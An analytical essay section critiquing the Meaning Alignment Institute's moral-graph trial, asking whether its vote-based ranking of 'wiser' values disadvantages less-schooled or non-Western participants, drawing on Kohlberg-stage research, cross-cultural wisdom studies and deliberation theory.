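The same arithmetic is less reassuring about small groups. About 15 people never got a card. If only 20 participants had left school without a diploma, most of them could be among those 15.

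Edelman and Klingefjord report that Republicans endorsed their own values even more strongly than Democrats endorsed theirs, and were more likely to find the process clarifying. Americans without a degree lean Republican, so this is weak evidence that the interview did not alienate people without degrees. But party is a poor proxy for education, since each party has millions of voters both with and without degrees.

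### Cards that are concrete or sound like rules

Suppose one parent's card is about getting homework done before the computer goes on, and another's is about building habits that last. Both parents might handle the boy in the homework question the same way. Yet the software would probably keep their cards separate, because it merges two cards only if they are about equally detailed.

Once the cards are separate, the model can treat one as a wiser version of the other. It is easy to write a story in which a parent stops enforcing the homework rule after realizing it was meant to build lasting habits, because a general value can nearly always be described as covering a concrete one. The opposite story, in which a parent believes in good habits for years but gets nowhere until they set a fixed time for homework, is just as realistic and happens to many parents, but it takes more imagination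 to see it as a gain in wisdom.

Concrete cards may also get fewer direct votes. A card about homework looks irrelevant to someone working on the question about January 6, and the software favors cards that a high share of viewers have already chosen. A card that fits only one question could therefore end up rarely shown. The harm would be limited, because direct votes do not create arrows.

The Institute fairly replies that a shared interview format makes the cards about equally detailed. But the interview protects concrete values only by turning them into general concerns. The more thoroughly the chatbot does this, the fewer concrete cards there are to be judged less wise, but the more participants have their values rewritten.

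It is also unclear whether people with less schooling produce more concrete cards, since neither account of the trial compares cards by participants' education.

### Votes that decide less

Everyone in the trial had the same number of votes, but equal votes do not guarantee equal influence. Suppose 40 percent of voters choose value B over value A 80 percent of the time, while the other 60 percent vote at random. B then wins with 62 percent of the vote (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62), and its lead comes entirely from the minority who favor it.

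The imbalance remains even if the larger group mildly prefers A. To cancel out the minority, the 60 percent would have to favor A seven times in ten. If they favored it six times in ten, B would still win with 56 percent. A group's influence depends on its size multiplied by how far its votes are from an even split.

With 15 randomly chosen voters, whether B's lead becomes an edge depends heavily on how large a dissenting minority Edelman and Klingefjord would count as "substantial".

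| Rule | Chance that an edge from A to B appears |
|---|---|
| More than half vote for B | 83% |
| Fewer than a third vote for A | 27% |
| Fewer than a fifth vote for A | 4% |

Their second filter would probably remove this edge too. It rejects pairs with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. With four possible answers, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 2 bits, when each answer gets a quarter of the votes. If the 60 percent choose at random among all four answers, the entropy is about 1.8 bits.

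Under the simple majority rule in the 2024 paper, a consistent minority could usually decide for everyone, which the stricter rule in the 2023 report would usually prevent. But the stricter rule doesn't give the less consistent voters any more influence, because it leaves the pair unranked and the minority's preference is not recorded either.

The filter also can't distinguish confusion from disagreement. The same 62 to 38 split would occur if 62 percent of people were sure about B and 38 percent were equally sure about A. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because only the confused voters would change their answers. But in the trial, participants judged each of their three stories only once.

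A tendency to agree with whatever one reads may be a greater danger than random votes. If people with less schooling have this tendency, they will say "yes" to a story more often than "no", whether it moves from A to B or from B to A. Suppose the 60 percent say "yes" to 70 percent of all stories. A story that moves from A to B then gets 74 percent "yes" votes, and one that moves from B to A gets 50 percent. Their votes would support whichever direction GPT-4 had chosen, and a filter for disagreement would be less likely to catch this because it looks like agreement.

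### Do people with less schooling vote less consistently?

The sorting task with Dutch students and Russian pupils is the closest thing to direct evidence. The pupils, whom Boom and colleagues describe as "less-educated and younger", followed Kohlberg's order less closely than the students did. But individuals varied widely. If their scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen 14-year-old would match Kohlberg's order better than a randomly chosen 1998 student nearly one time in five.

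Schooling is only one of several differences between the groups. The students were Dutch and about nine years older than the youngest pupils. They sorted the statements on a computer, which showed them in random order, while the Russian pupils sorted paper cards in small groups, all starting from the same fixed order. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

Groups with the same level of schooling can still have different averages. Both Dutch groups consisted of undergraduates, but the difference between their averages is statistically significant and equals about a quarter of the gap between the 1998 students and the 14-year-olds.

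A group can also be consistent without following Kohlberg's order. With the ordering and spacing that best fitted each group, the average correlation was .66 for the 16-year-old Russians and .62 for the 1999 Dutch students. By this measure, the Russian pupils agreed with one another at least as much as the Dutch students did, although much of that agreement was probably about the lowest statements.

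More importantly, none of these people were adults who had left school early. Studies of teenagers can't show how a 45-year-old electrician without a degree would vote, because a 14-year-old has had less schooling than the electrician and has also had no job, marriage or children.

### Schooling, verbal ability and stage scores

The Defining Issues Test has been given to a wider range of adults. According to Rest and colleagues, education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores in large, mixed samples. On the test's 100-point scale, junior high students typically average in the 20s, high school students in the 30s and college students in the 40s. Graduate students in moral philosophy and political science average in the 60s.

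Age alone can't explain this pattern. In *Relation of Moral Judgment Development to Formal Education* (1985), Rest and Thoma followed people for six years after high school. The moral judgment scores of those who attended college for several years kept rising, while the others' leveled off. People who choose college may already have been developing differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that college caused the gains. But it suggests that adults without a degree will, on average, give less weight to postconventional considerations.

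Educated people may score higher on the Defining Issues Test because they read better. The psychologist David Lykken asked whether the test measured anything apart from verbal ability, and Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) took up his question in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* They found that intellectually gifted adolescents scored high for their age and concluded that verbal ability accounted for this. Once they controlled for verbal ability, the test's links with other traits largely disappeared.

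In their reply, *Does Moral Judgment Development Reduce to Political Attitudes or Verbal Ability?*, Thoma, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) reviewed studies that had measured both moral judgment and verbal ability. They found that moral judgment scores still predicted other outcomes after controlling for verbal ability.

The reply is more convincing for adults in general, because gifted teenagers are an unusual group to generalize from. It also fits the modest correlations between verbal intelligence and moral reasoning that Boom and colleagues cite. If education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores, it correlates with them at about .55 to .71, which is higher than any of the correlations they cite for verbal intelligence. Reading ability is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

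But the test could measure something beyond verbal ability that isn't better moral judgment. College also teaches people which arguments sound respectable. A graduate may give more weight to "the basis for social cooperation" than to "what the neighbors would think" because they understand the first idea better, or because they have learned that it sounds more educated.

Either explanation would produce the same votes in a moral graph. If a story moved from a conventional value to a postconventional one, graduates would probably accept it more often and more consistently than other people. Combined with the arithmetic of consistency, this could give a graduate minority control over the upper part of a graph. The effect depends on how many pairs differ in stage, and it may not appear at all on a pair such as discipline and curiosity.

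### Social class and quarrels

All of this evidence comes from dilemmas that strangers wrote. But in *Social Class and Wise Reasoning about Interpersonal Conflicts across Regions, Persons and Situations*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) found that people of lower social class reasoned more wisely about conflicts in their own lives.

The researchers defined "wise reasoning" as recognizing the limits of your own knowledge, allowing that a situation may change, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a way to reconcile them. In an online survey, 2,145 Americans recalled a recent conflict and answered questions about how they had approached it. On average, people of higher social class reported less wise reasoning than people of lower class, and people in richer regions reported less than people in poorer ones.

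People may misjudge their own humility in a survey like this, so a second study had raters score interviews. Adults from working-class and middle-class backgrounds read letters to a newspaper advice column and discussed with an interviewer how the situations might develop. Lower social class was again associated with wiser reasoning, and differences in cognitive ability did not explain the result.

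Brienza and Grossmann's explanation is that people with less money depend more on relatives, neighbors and coworkers, so they can't easily walk away from a quarrel and have more reason to understand the other side. A wealthier person can hire help or move. Consistent with this, the class difference appeared for conflicts between people but not for conflicts in society at large.

This is serious evidence against the idea that more schooling means better judgments about wisdom. Considering other perspectives is close to Kohlberg's test of reversibility, and reconciling them is close to the Institute's idea of balancing values. By these criteria, a parent without a degree might have more to teach than a professor about a child who won't do his homework. The question about January 6 is different, because nobody has to get along with the rioters.

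Such a parent would not necessarily do well in the procedure. The studies measured how people reason through a conflict, while the trial asked people to approve a general description of a value and then judge a paragraph about a stranger. Someone could handle a quarrel with a sister-in-law very tactfully and still have trouble listing what they pay attention to when they do. Class also isn't the same as education, because the researchers' measure of class included income as well.

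If both sets of evidence are right, the procedure's format matters more than its participants' wisdom. The interview would need to draw out what less educated people know about their own conflicts, and the card would need to preserve it.

### What critics of deliberation would recognize

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that being in the same room doesn't make citizens equal participants in a deliberation. Some people are better at expressing their views in ways that others consider reasonable, and some are listened to more readily whatever they say. She cited research on American juries, which found that men and people of higher status tend to talk more and are more likely to lead the group.

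Giving everyone more time to speak would not solve this, because listeners can discount someone without realizing it. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own words without having to show that it serves a common purpose.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that the norms of deliberation favor speech that is general, unemotional and orderly, moving from premises to a conclusion. People learn to speak that way at school and in professional jobs, so a discussion can exclude people without anyone intending it. Young wanted to count greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as proper political communication too. She also warned that when a discussion aims at the common good, privileged people can more easily present their own view as the common one.

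The Institute's procedure avoids much of what Sanders described. Participants never meet, so they can't interrupt each other, hear each other's accents or elect a foreman. A cleaner's vote counts the same as a surgeon's. The chatbot also asks for personal stories and role models, which brings the procedure closer to Young's proposal than most public consultations are.

However, the public doesn't see the story a participant tells in the interview, only a general statement that a model makes from it. Young thought that having to make roughly this conversion would favor the educated, but here the model does it for everybody. This could help people who find such statements hard to write, as long as the model gets them right.

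Young's warning about the common good applies more directly. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* says that the interview should filter out collective goals, and that asking for "wise" values should discourage people from choosing what serves themselves or their group. The post justifies this by assuming that most problems have an outcome in which everyone gains. It accepts that some problems are about who wins and who loses, and warns against using the process on these, especially where the powerful could use it against the powerless.

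But participants may not separate values from interests in that way. A mother who works nights might say that advice about sparking her son's curiosity is for parents who are home in the evening. She is speaking up for the interests of people in her position, and she is also giving a good reason to doubt the advice. An interviewer looking for a value that everyone can share might record her love for her son and leave out the complaint.

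### Who speaks and who has influence

Evidence from real deliberations partly supports both sides. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gets balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups with trained moderators, and answers the same survey before and after. *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2018) scored the quality of what people said in one such poll of citizens from across the European Union. Working-class participants were less likely to make high-quality contributions, much as Sanders and Young would have predicted.

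But the scores measured things like how fully people justified their positions, and Young objects that these standards already favor one way of speaking. A low score could mean that someone contributed less, or that they contributed in a form the scale undervalues.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for unequal influence in small groups from 21 deliberative polls. They found that the groups did not regularly move toward the opinions that educated, wealthy or male participants held at the start, as would be expected if these participants had dominated. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation and the Challenge of Inequality*, also concludes that well-designed deliberation can keep social inequalities from distorting the result.

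This is the best reply to Sanders, because it measures the final effect on people's opinions. It may not carry over to a moral graph. Deliberative polls have moderators who draw out quiet participants, materials that present both sides, and other citizens who can answer back. The Institute uses a chatbot to draw people out, but its stories are one-sided.

### What the moral graph trial can show

The trial had no quota for education or income. Online panels such as Prolific's tend to attract people with more schooling than average, so a sample can match the country's politics and still include few people who left school early. Edelman and Klingefjord say in their 2023 report that the process works across demographics, citing politics, gender and age, and that they hope to test income levels soon. Klingefjord and colleagues list cultural differences and the time required, but not schooling,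 among the trial's limitations.

The raw data might fill the gap. Participants gave "basic background data" when they signed up, and the Institute released data about them along with the graph. The published accounts don't specify whether the background questions covered education, but the description of the export format in the project's repository might. If the released data doesn't include education, nobody can test any of the three disadvantages from the release alone.

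If data on participants' education are available, the simplest analysis would be to count how many of the roughly 25 people who felt poorly represented by their merged card had no degree. If half of all participants had no degree and schooling made no difference, the expected count would be 12 or 13. A count of 18 or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

To see whether cards from less educated participants lose comparisons, an analyst could calculate the share of each card's contributors who had a degree and check whether arrows tend to run toward cards with a higher share. With about six people to a card, these shares would be rough, but there are 100 arrows to compare. If the arrows do tend to run that way, it could be because the procedure favors graduates' style or because their values really were wiser, so the analyst would also have to read the cards.

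The votes could reveal a difference in agreement between people with and without degrees across the whole trial. If the 1,500 answers were split evenly between the two groups, a gap of more than five percentage points in how often they said "yes" would be unlikely to arise by chance. The true margin is somewhat wider because each person gave three answers. But a single arrow would average only 15 votes, seven or eight from each group. That is far too few to show whether graduates had decided a particular comparison, even with complete data.

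## Are non-Western participants disadvantaged?

Schooling differs within every country, and ideas about right and wrong also differ between countries. The 2023 trial can't show how such differences between countries would affect a moral graph, because all 500 participants were American. Klingefjord and colleagues write that it remains to be seen how well their procedure works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

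Culture could affect a graph in two ways. People outside the West might hold values, such as deference to parents, that tend to lose comparisons. They might also mean something different by "wise", so they would judge differently when asked the same question. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, though not with values cards.

### Which stages appear where

Kohlberg claimed that his stages come in the same order in every culture. By 1985, when the psychologist John Snarey reviewed the tests of that claim, researchers had carried out some 45 studies in 27 countries. In *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”*, Edwards (1985) drew on that review and her own fieldwork in Kenya, and judged that the first four stages were a fairly solid sequence in many different cultures.

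John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed the evidence again in 2007. The textbook chapter *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* cites both reviews for the conclusion that people go through the stages in the same order everywhere but at different rates. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also judged that the criteria for a strict stage model are met across cultures.

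Postconventional reasoning (stages 5 and 6) was much rarer. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, report that none of the eight traditional folk societies (tribal or village communities) in Snarey's review showed any. Stage 5 is uncommon everywhere, so one small study could miss it by chance. But if one adult in 20 in these communities reasoned at stage 5, and researchers interviewed 20 adults in each, they would miss stage 5 in all eight only about 3 times in 10,000. Either people there rarely reason this way, or the scorers failed to recognize it when they did.

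At the lower stages, Kohlberg's order does seem to match local opinion. Edwards and two colleagues interviewed 12 men in Kokwet, a Kipsigis village in western Kenya. Six had a reputation as the most honest men in the village, and neighbors often asked them to help settle disputes. The other six were about as wealthy and educated but had no such reputation. The respected men used more stage 3 reasoning, and the others used more stage 2. Tietjen and Walker found a similar pattern among 22 men in Papua New Guinea.

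One question in Kokwet was about a father who promised his son that the boy could spend his own earnings on a record player, then asked for the money to repair a radio. A 47-year-old without a special reputation said that it is bad to break your word and nobody wants to do it. A 75-year-old whom the village consulted, and who had never been to school, thought that the father was entitled to ask, that the request would show whether the boy's heart "is straight", and that the boy should keep his money next time, since he is a good child.

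These groups are tiny, and the respected men were about seven years older on average. Still, the villagers had come close to answering the Institute's question, because they had already decided whose judgment to trust. Stage 3 reasoning, which Kohlberg counts as conventional, set those men apart. A graph that matched his order of stages all the way up would rank that reasoning below the stage 4 reasoning common among American adults.

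### Reasoning the scorers missed

Kohlberg developed his theory largely from research with city dwellers, and his scorers compare each answer with sample arguments in a manual. When Snarey reviewed interviews from other cultures, he found complete, well-argued answers that fitted none of the stage definitions. Often the stated reason resembled one stage, while the speaker's view of society seemed to belong to the next.

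Snarey, Reimer and Kohlberg interviewed members of Israeli kibbutzim, communities that hold property in common. Some members argued from the good of the collective, which the scorers first guessed was stage 4 reasoning but later decided was fully stage 5. For example, a member might say that everyone must keep the rules because equality depends on them. That sounds like a defense of law and order, but the speaker may be using equality as a principle to criticize any society, including the kibbutz.

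Sachdeva and colleagues describe other cases that Kohlberg's theory handles badly:

- In a study in India, the unity of life emerged as a moral principle, one that connects people with animals and plants. Kohlberg never discussed it.
- Buddhist monks in Ladakh, in northern India, scored lower than laypeople. The researchers concluded that the theory could not account for the monks' principles of cooperation and nonviolence.
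- In Taiwan, people's scores could change depending on whether they reasoned about a dilemma as a son or as a father.

The result from Ladakh is the hardest to reconcile with the view that wisdom and moral stage go together. In Kenya, people trusted by their community scored higher than their neighbors, but in Ladakh the monks, who devote their lives to a moral discipline, scored lower.

The same mistakes could distort the test for a stage ladder. Suppose two cards both express stage 5 reasoning, one about individual rights and the other about communal equality, and participants judge the individual rights card wiser. Coders who know only American examples might place the communal card at stage 4 and wrongly count the edge between them as upward. In an international graph, such mistakes could add up to an apparent ladder, so the coders would need to know the cultures the cards came from.

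### Kohlberg's reply and the defense of the lower stages

Kohlberg conceded part of this in 1983, when he accepted, in a response to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, that his dilemmas and scoring had left out special obligations to family, friends and the groups a person belongs to. But he kept his focus on justice, and defended it with the Socratic claim that virtue is one thing, justice.

Edwards hypothesizes that people in non-Western societies may have a much more sophisticated understanding of obligations that come with a role, such as those between relatives, than most Americans do. If she is right, Kohlberg's interviews left out the part of morality where those people would have done best.

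Gibbs, a close colleague of Kohlberg's, proposed a larger change. He argued in the late 1970s that stages 5 and 6 are reflections on morality, not developmental stages in Piaget's sense, and that they depend more on education and cultural background than on mental maturity. In his version, stages 1 and 2 are immature morality and stages 3 and 4 are mature. Kohlberg came to accept that some development is "soft", but only beyond stage 5.

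Gibbs's version fits the international evidence much better because it keeps the stages that researchers found widely and no longer uses the rare ones to measure maturity. On this view, a Kokwet elder who reasons at stage 3 and an American lawyer who reasons at stage 5 are both morally mature. If a graph ranked the lawyer's value higher because of its stage, the elder would be at a disadvantage, since the ranking would mostly reflect the lawyer's education and background.

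### When custom is a moral matter

The anthropologist Richard Shweder made a more basic objection to the distinction psychologists drew between morality and custom. Elliot Turiel had found that children as young as three treat hitting someone differently from leaving a coat on the floor. They think hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, but that the rule about coats depends on the school. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller did fieldwork in Bhubaneswar, India, and concluded that people there did not regard any social rule as merely conventional. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, the transgressions Turiel would have called conventional were more like moral ones there.

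Studies of children outside the West give some support to Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. In Hong Kong and Korea, children rated moral violations as more serious than breaches of convention, although they began to distinguish the two later than American children. Korean kindergartners thought both were impermissible. So people in many places may recognize this distinction without concluding that customs are optional.

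Researchers now often distinguish three kinds of moral concern. An ethic of autonomy is about harm and individual rights. *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* explains that an ethic of community covers social roles, duty, hierarchy and interdependence, and that an ethic of divinity covers the sacred and the order of the natural world. Kohlberg's postconventional stages are mainly about rights and justice, so people who reason from duty or the sacred have fewer ways to reach them. The Institute's definition of wisdom doesn't have this restriction, since someone can gain a clearer view of a duty as easily as of a right.

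The contrast between Western and non-Western people is too crude, however. Haidt, Koller and Dias told people in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. In both countries, richer participants tended to see no moral violation, while poorer participants tended to judge the acts as bad as harmful ones, so wealthy Brazilians answered more like wealthy Philadelphians than like poorer Brazilians. *Moral Development in Culture* describes a similar criticism of labeling whole continents "individualist" or "collectivist". People in both Western and non-Western societies value autonomy and interdependence.

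A graph that favored autonomy could therefore disadvantage some Americans as well. It would still affect more people in places where concerns about duty and the sacred are more common.

### What people mean by "wise"

People might hold different values and still agree about what makes a person wise. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 2,700 people in countries including China, India, Japan, Morocco, Peru, South Africa and the United States. Participants compared how a scientist, a politician, a religious person, a 75-year-old, themselves and others would handle a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They made these comparisons on 19 characteristics, then rated how wise each person was.

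The researchers grouped the samples into eight regions and found the same two broad qualities behind the comparisons in each. One, which they called "reflective orientation", includes thinking before acting, using logic and controlling one's emotions. The other, "socio-emotional awareness", includes caring about people's feelings and recognizing that one might be wrong.

| Quality | How it related to wisdom |
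|---|---|
| Reflection | People rated more reflective individuals wiser in every region |
| Experience | Applying past experience was part of reflection and one of the strongest predictors of wisdom everywhere |
| Care and humility | Both belonged to socio-emotional awareness, which had a weaker link with wisdom |
| Piety | Attention to "nature or divinity" fitted differently into the two qualities in different regions |
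| Considering other perspectives | Chinese participants associated it with care, Indian participants with reflection |

These results are good evidence that people outside the West also see reflection as part of wisdom. Balance is harder to assess because the study had no item on whether a wise person reconciles competing values. The closest items were about thinking about an issue in many ways and considering someone else's perspective.

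When Rudnev and colleagues held reflection constant, people in India, China, South Africa, Slovakia, and Korea and Japan rated more caring individuals slightly less wise. In North America, South America and Morocco, care made no clear difference. Care therefore did not count for more in Asia and Africa than in North America, as you might expect it to. Across the whole sample, participants still gave the highest ratings to people who seemed both reflective and caring.

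The regional difference may be partly a statistical effect. Reflection and care were most closely linked in the five regions where care counted against someone, with correlations of .75 to .88, compared with .33 to .58 in the other three. When two qualities nearly always appear together, it is hard to estimate their separate effects. The weight given to care can even change sign while its correlation with wisdom ratings stays the same. Across all regions, reflection correlated .47 with wisdom ratings, and care correlated .23. With those two figures fixed, care has a weight of about −.18 if reflection and care correlate at .69, the overall average, but about +.04 if they correlate at .41, as in South America.

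Piety is a more plausible case of cultural variation. Attention to nature or divinity had an unusual place in the answers of the Meitei sample in India and the Zulu and Sepedi samples in South Africa. Rudnev and colleagues cautiously suggest that these more traditional communities emphasize both more. In such a community, prayer might be part of making a wise decision. The researchers acknowledge that asking about specific behavior such as praying might have revealed another dimension of wisdom.

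The samples were not representative of their countries, and those from Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru consisted of university students. A standard questionnaire may also make cultures look more alike than they would if people described wisdom in their own words. The study asked about wise people rather than wise values. Participants across regions largely agreed about who was reflective but agreed less about who was caring, so people who share a standard may still judge a particular case differently.

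### Two cards about parents

Suppose that a graph includes these two invented cards, both for the context "when parents oppose an adult child's plans".

| Honoring Parents' Guidance | Weighing Parents' Advice |
|---|---|
| What my parents have learned from hard times | The reasons behind my parents' advice |
| What I owe them for raising me | Parts of my life they may not understand |
| How my choice will affect the whole family | Whether I could stand by my choice if it went badly |

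A 24-year-old woman has a job offer in a distant city, and her parents want her to stay. Two voters read about the case. Both believe that a wise person thinks before acting, learns from experience and considers others.

The first voter lives where young adults usually support themselves. The parents have pensions and know little about their daughter's profession, and she will bear most of the consequences of a mistake. To this voter, simply obeying them looks like a failure to think. The arrow should point to "Weighing Parents' Advice".

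The other voter lives where families pool their income. The parents have watched several relatives move to the city and return in debt, and their younger son's school fees depend on what the daughter earns. To this voter, the daughter's confidence in her own judgment looks like inexperience. The voter thinks she would become wiser by recognizing how much her parents know and how many people her choice affects, so the arrow should point to "Honoring Parents' Guidance".

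The two voters have the same idea of wisdom but reach opposite conclusions because they assume different facts. Edwards distinguishes disagreements like this from those that would remain even if people agreed on the facts. The voters might also disagree in this second way, if one gives more weight to gratitude and the other to independence. Sachdeva and colleagues cite research by Shweder, Jensen and Goldstein, which found that family sleeping arrangements in India and North America varied with the relative weight people gave to different moral values.

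The Institute's definition does not settle which card should be judged wiser, because each can include what matters in the other, depending on the story that goes with it. "Weighing Parents' Advice" may look more comprehensive because someone can weigh advice and then follow it, but someone can also think carefully about whose judgment to trust and decide to trust their parents'.

More detailed contexts could preserve both arrows, one for when a family pools its income and the other for when the adult child lives independently. The Taiwanese results suggest recording the person's role too, since people may judge differently as a parent than as a child. But the language model takes the context from a user's question, and users often leave out what seems normal to them, so someone whose whole town pools family income may not mention it.

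We also can't safely assume which way a country would vote. In Kenya, Edwards used a dilemma about a man named Daniel, whose brother had paid for his schooling. After the brother has an accident, their parents tell Daniel to pay his nephew's school fees, but he can't afford both those and his own son's. The interviewer asked whether a grown son has to obey all his parents' wishes. Many people used a proverb in their answers, and the proverbs Edwards quotes advise looking after yourself first. A 75-year-old man said that if sparks land on you while you are holding a baby, you brush off your own first, even if the baby is yours.

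Some Americans value deference too. One value the Institute drew from its own participants was about helping someone see their life "from the eyes of someone older".

If two countries did lean in opposite directions, a combined graph could still hide it. Suppose that 75 percent of voters in one country, but only 25 percent in the other, think it wiser to move from honoring parents' guidance to weighing their advice. If four-fifths of the voters come from the first country, 65 percent of all voters will agree. With 15 randomly chosen voters and a simple majority rule, the edge will appear in the graph about 89 percent of the time.

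Now suppose voters in the second country had their own graph and a story about the opposite move, which 75 percent of them accepted. The opposite edge would then appear in their graph about 98 percent of the time. In the combined graph, these voters would lose because there were fewer of them, even though they understood the question and applied the same idea of wisdom.

The Institute would hope for a third card, perhaps about knowing when to defer to parents and when to decide for yourself. Voters in both countries might judge it wiser than the other two. But they could agree on the card and still disagree about which decisions it leaves to parents. Voters in one country might include jobs and marriage, while voters in the other might include almost nothing after age 18. If the card didn't specify which decisions to leave to parents, the language model would have to choose, and it might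 choose as the American voters would.

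## If the ranking does resemble a stage ladder, is that a fault?

Suppose coders found that most arrows in the Institute's graph pointed from a lower Kohlberg stage to a higher one. A critic would call this bias, but a follower of Kohlberg would call it confirmation, since two different methods that reach the same result support each other.

The resemblance counts in the ranking's favor only if the voters' order and Kohlberg's were reached independently. If GPT-4 learned what moral progress sounds like from books that Kohlberg influenced, and then chose the pairs and wrote the stories, the voters' order is partly a copy of Kohlberg's. If the order did come from the voters, Charles Taylor and Jürgen Habermas offer two serious arguments in its favor.

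### Removing an error

Taylor prefers to start a moral argument from something the other person already believes, rather than deduce everything from a principle that any rational person has to accept. Someone who defends a murderous policy usually argues that this case is an exception, not that killing is fine. The dispute is then about whether his argument holds up by standards he shares.

Taylor compares moral outlooks in a similar way, by examining the move from one to the other. If you mistake a coat in a dark hallway for a man and then switch on the light, you trust the second look because you know that light helps you see. You don't need a third view to check it against. Likewise, if someone changes their outlook by clearing up a confusion or noticing something they had overlooked, the later outlook is better than the earlier one, though it may still be wrong and a better one may follow.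 Taylor calls this improvement an epistemic gain. Klingefjord and colleagues base the clarifying part of their definition of wisdom on this idea.

Some steps up Kohlberg's ladder pass this test. The man who wanted everyone to obey the law because laws hold society together had overlooked that Nazi Germany held together too, and he can see this without first accepting stage 5. But people can also gain by moving down the ladder. Someone who obeys only her own conscience may notice that her neighbors, following theirs, reach different conclusions, and come to value the law because it settles their disputes. A step in either direction can pass Taylor's test if it corrects an error, so the test would justify a ladder only if nearly all such corrections led upward.

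The test also requires the error to be real. In the astronomy story, discipline leaves the narrator exhausted, but GPT-4 invented that exhaustion. Voters who say the narrator became wiser agree that curiosity would cure the exhaustion, but their votes don't show that people who live by discipline are actually exhausted.

*Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) objects more generally that even if Taylor's arguments vindicate one practice over another, someone who still rejects the vindicated practice isn't necessarily irrational. For example, a parent could admit that curiosity solved the narrator's problem and reasonably stick to discipline at home. This matters because the Institute wants to train models to use the winning value with everyone, rather than only record people's opinions in the graph.

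### Recognizing an order

Native speakers of English know that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule. A linguist can write down the rule and check it by asking speakers which phrases sound right. Habermas calls Kohlberg's theory a rational reconstruction, meaning a similar attempt to write down what people already know how to do. If people who have never heard of Kohlberg recognize the order of his stages, that is evidence that he described their competence correctly.

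On Habermas's view, a graph that matched the stages would support Kohlberg's theory. But in the Dutch and Russian sorting task, people clearly recognized only the lower part of Kohlberg's order, so Habermas's argument does little to justify ranking postconventional values above conventional ones.

Recognizing an order also shows only that people already hold it. French speakers put most adjectives after the noun, unlike English speakers, but neither language is more correct. Kohlberg and Habermas therefore both need a separate philosophical argument to show that a higher stage is better.

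Voters may also prefer a card about conscience because it sounds educated, or because it suits their politics, as Emler argued about stage 5. This objection is easy to overstate. Schools also teach that slavery was wrong, and a belief isn't false because everyone learned it in the same place. Shared schooling only makes agreement weaker evidence. If 500 people learned a judgment from the same few sources, their agreement adds little to the evidence from those sources, and much less than if they had each reached the judgment independently.

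### What did 89 percent agree to?

The Institute's best evidence that people accept the ranking is an 89 percent figure. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this figure in three different ways. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the Institute and researchers at several universities, adds a fourth.

| Source | What 89 percent accepted |
|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, results | Their value had a fair position between a neighbor judged wiser and one judged less wise |
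| Klingefjord and colleagues, abstract | The final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, appendix | The winning, wiser value belonged ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and its output were fair |

These are different claims. A woman who comes second for a job can think the panel treated her fairly and still believe she was the better candidate. Klingefjord and colleagues describe asking whether the position was fair, so the answers directly support only the claim about fairness. Some people may have said yes because they accept majority votes, or because they liked being ranked above the other neighbor.

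Yet their argument relies most on the endorsement version. In the appendix, they use it to claim that even people who began with ideological replies were impressed by the winning value. The breakdown by ideology that they publish covers a different question, which asked whether participants' values expressed what they cared about. If all 500 people answered the question about fairness, about 55 did not agree, and those 55 could include many of the most ideological participants.

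Klingefjord and colleagues also reason that if participants endorsed values wiser than their own, people may be able to evaluate the moral reasoning of an AI more advanced than they are. But finding a result fair takes much less understanding than checking the reasoning behind it.

The 89 percent has no baseline either. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison consultations of 300 Americans each on pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's comments, and the moral graph scored higher on every question they compared. But only the moral graph's participants saw their value between two neighbors, so the comparison doesn't show how many of them would have approved of a different arrangement.

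### Accepted or correct?

At most, the 89 percent is evidence that the ranking is legitimate, meaning that the people affected accept it and how the Institute made it. A legitimate ranking can still be false, just as voters in a fair election can choose a bad mayor. People could also reasonably object to a correct ranking if nobody had consulted them, and it would then lack legitimacy.

Klingefjord and colleagues divide legitimacy into two parts. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe it drew on an appropriate group and counted their input properly. It has output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. They acknowledge they didn't ask whether they had consulted the right group, or what people think of a model trained on the graph. The choice of group matters especially outside the United States, where people might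 use such a model without having had a vote.

Objections to a ladder can therefore concern different things, either the truth of the ranking or its legitimacy. Shared schooling weakens the case that the ranking is true, but it may make people more willing to accept the ranking. A hidden criterion undermines the ranking's legitimacy even if the criterion is sound.

### Judges who have tried both

John Stuart Mill was stricter about who should judge. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that people who have experienced both of two pleasures should decide which is higher. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the higher pleasure.

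The Institute's voters didn't have to meet this standard. Klingefjord and colleagues even consider it a strength of their method that participants could evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves".

People can sometimes judge a way of life well without having lived it. You don't need to have been a gambler to see that someone who quit and paid his debts is better off. But a value such as obedience to God may look very different to someone who lives by it. A voter who has never lived by it can easily see what it forbids, but may miss the relief of not having to decide everything alone.

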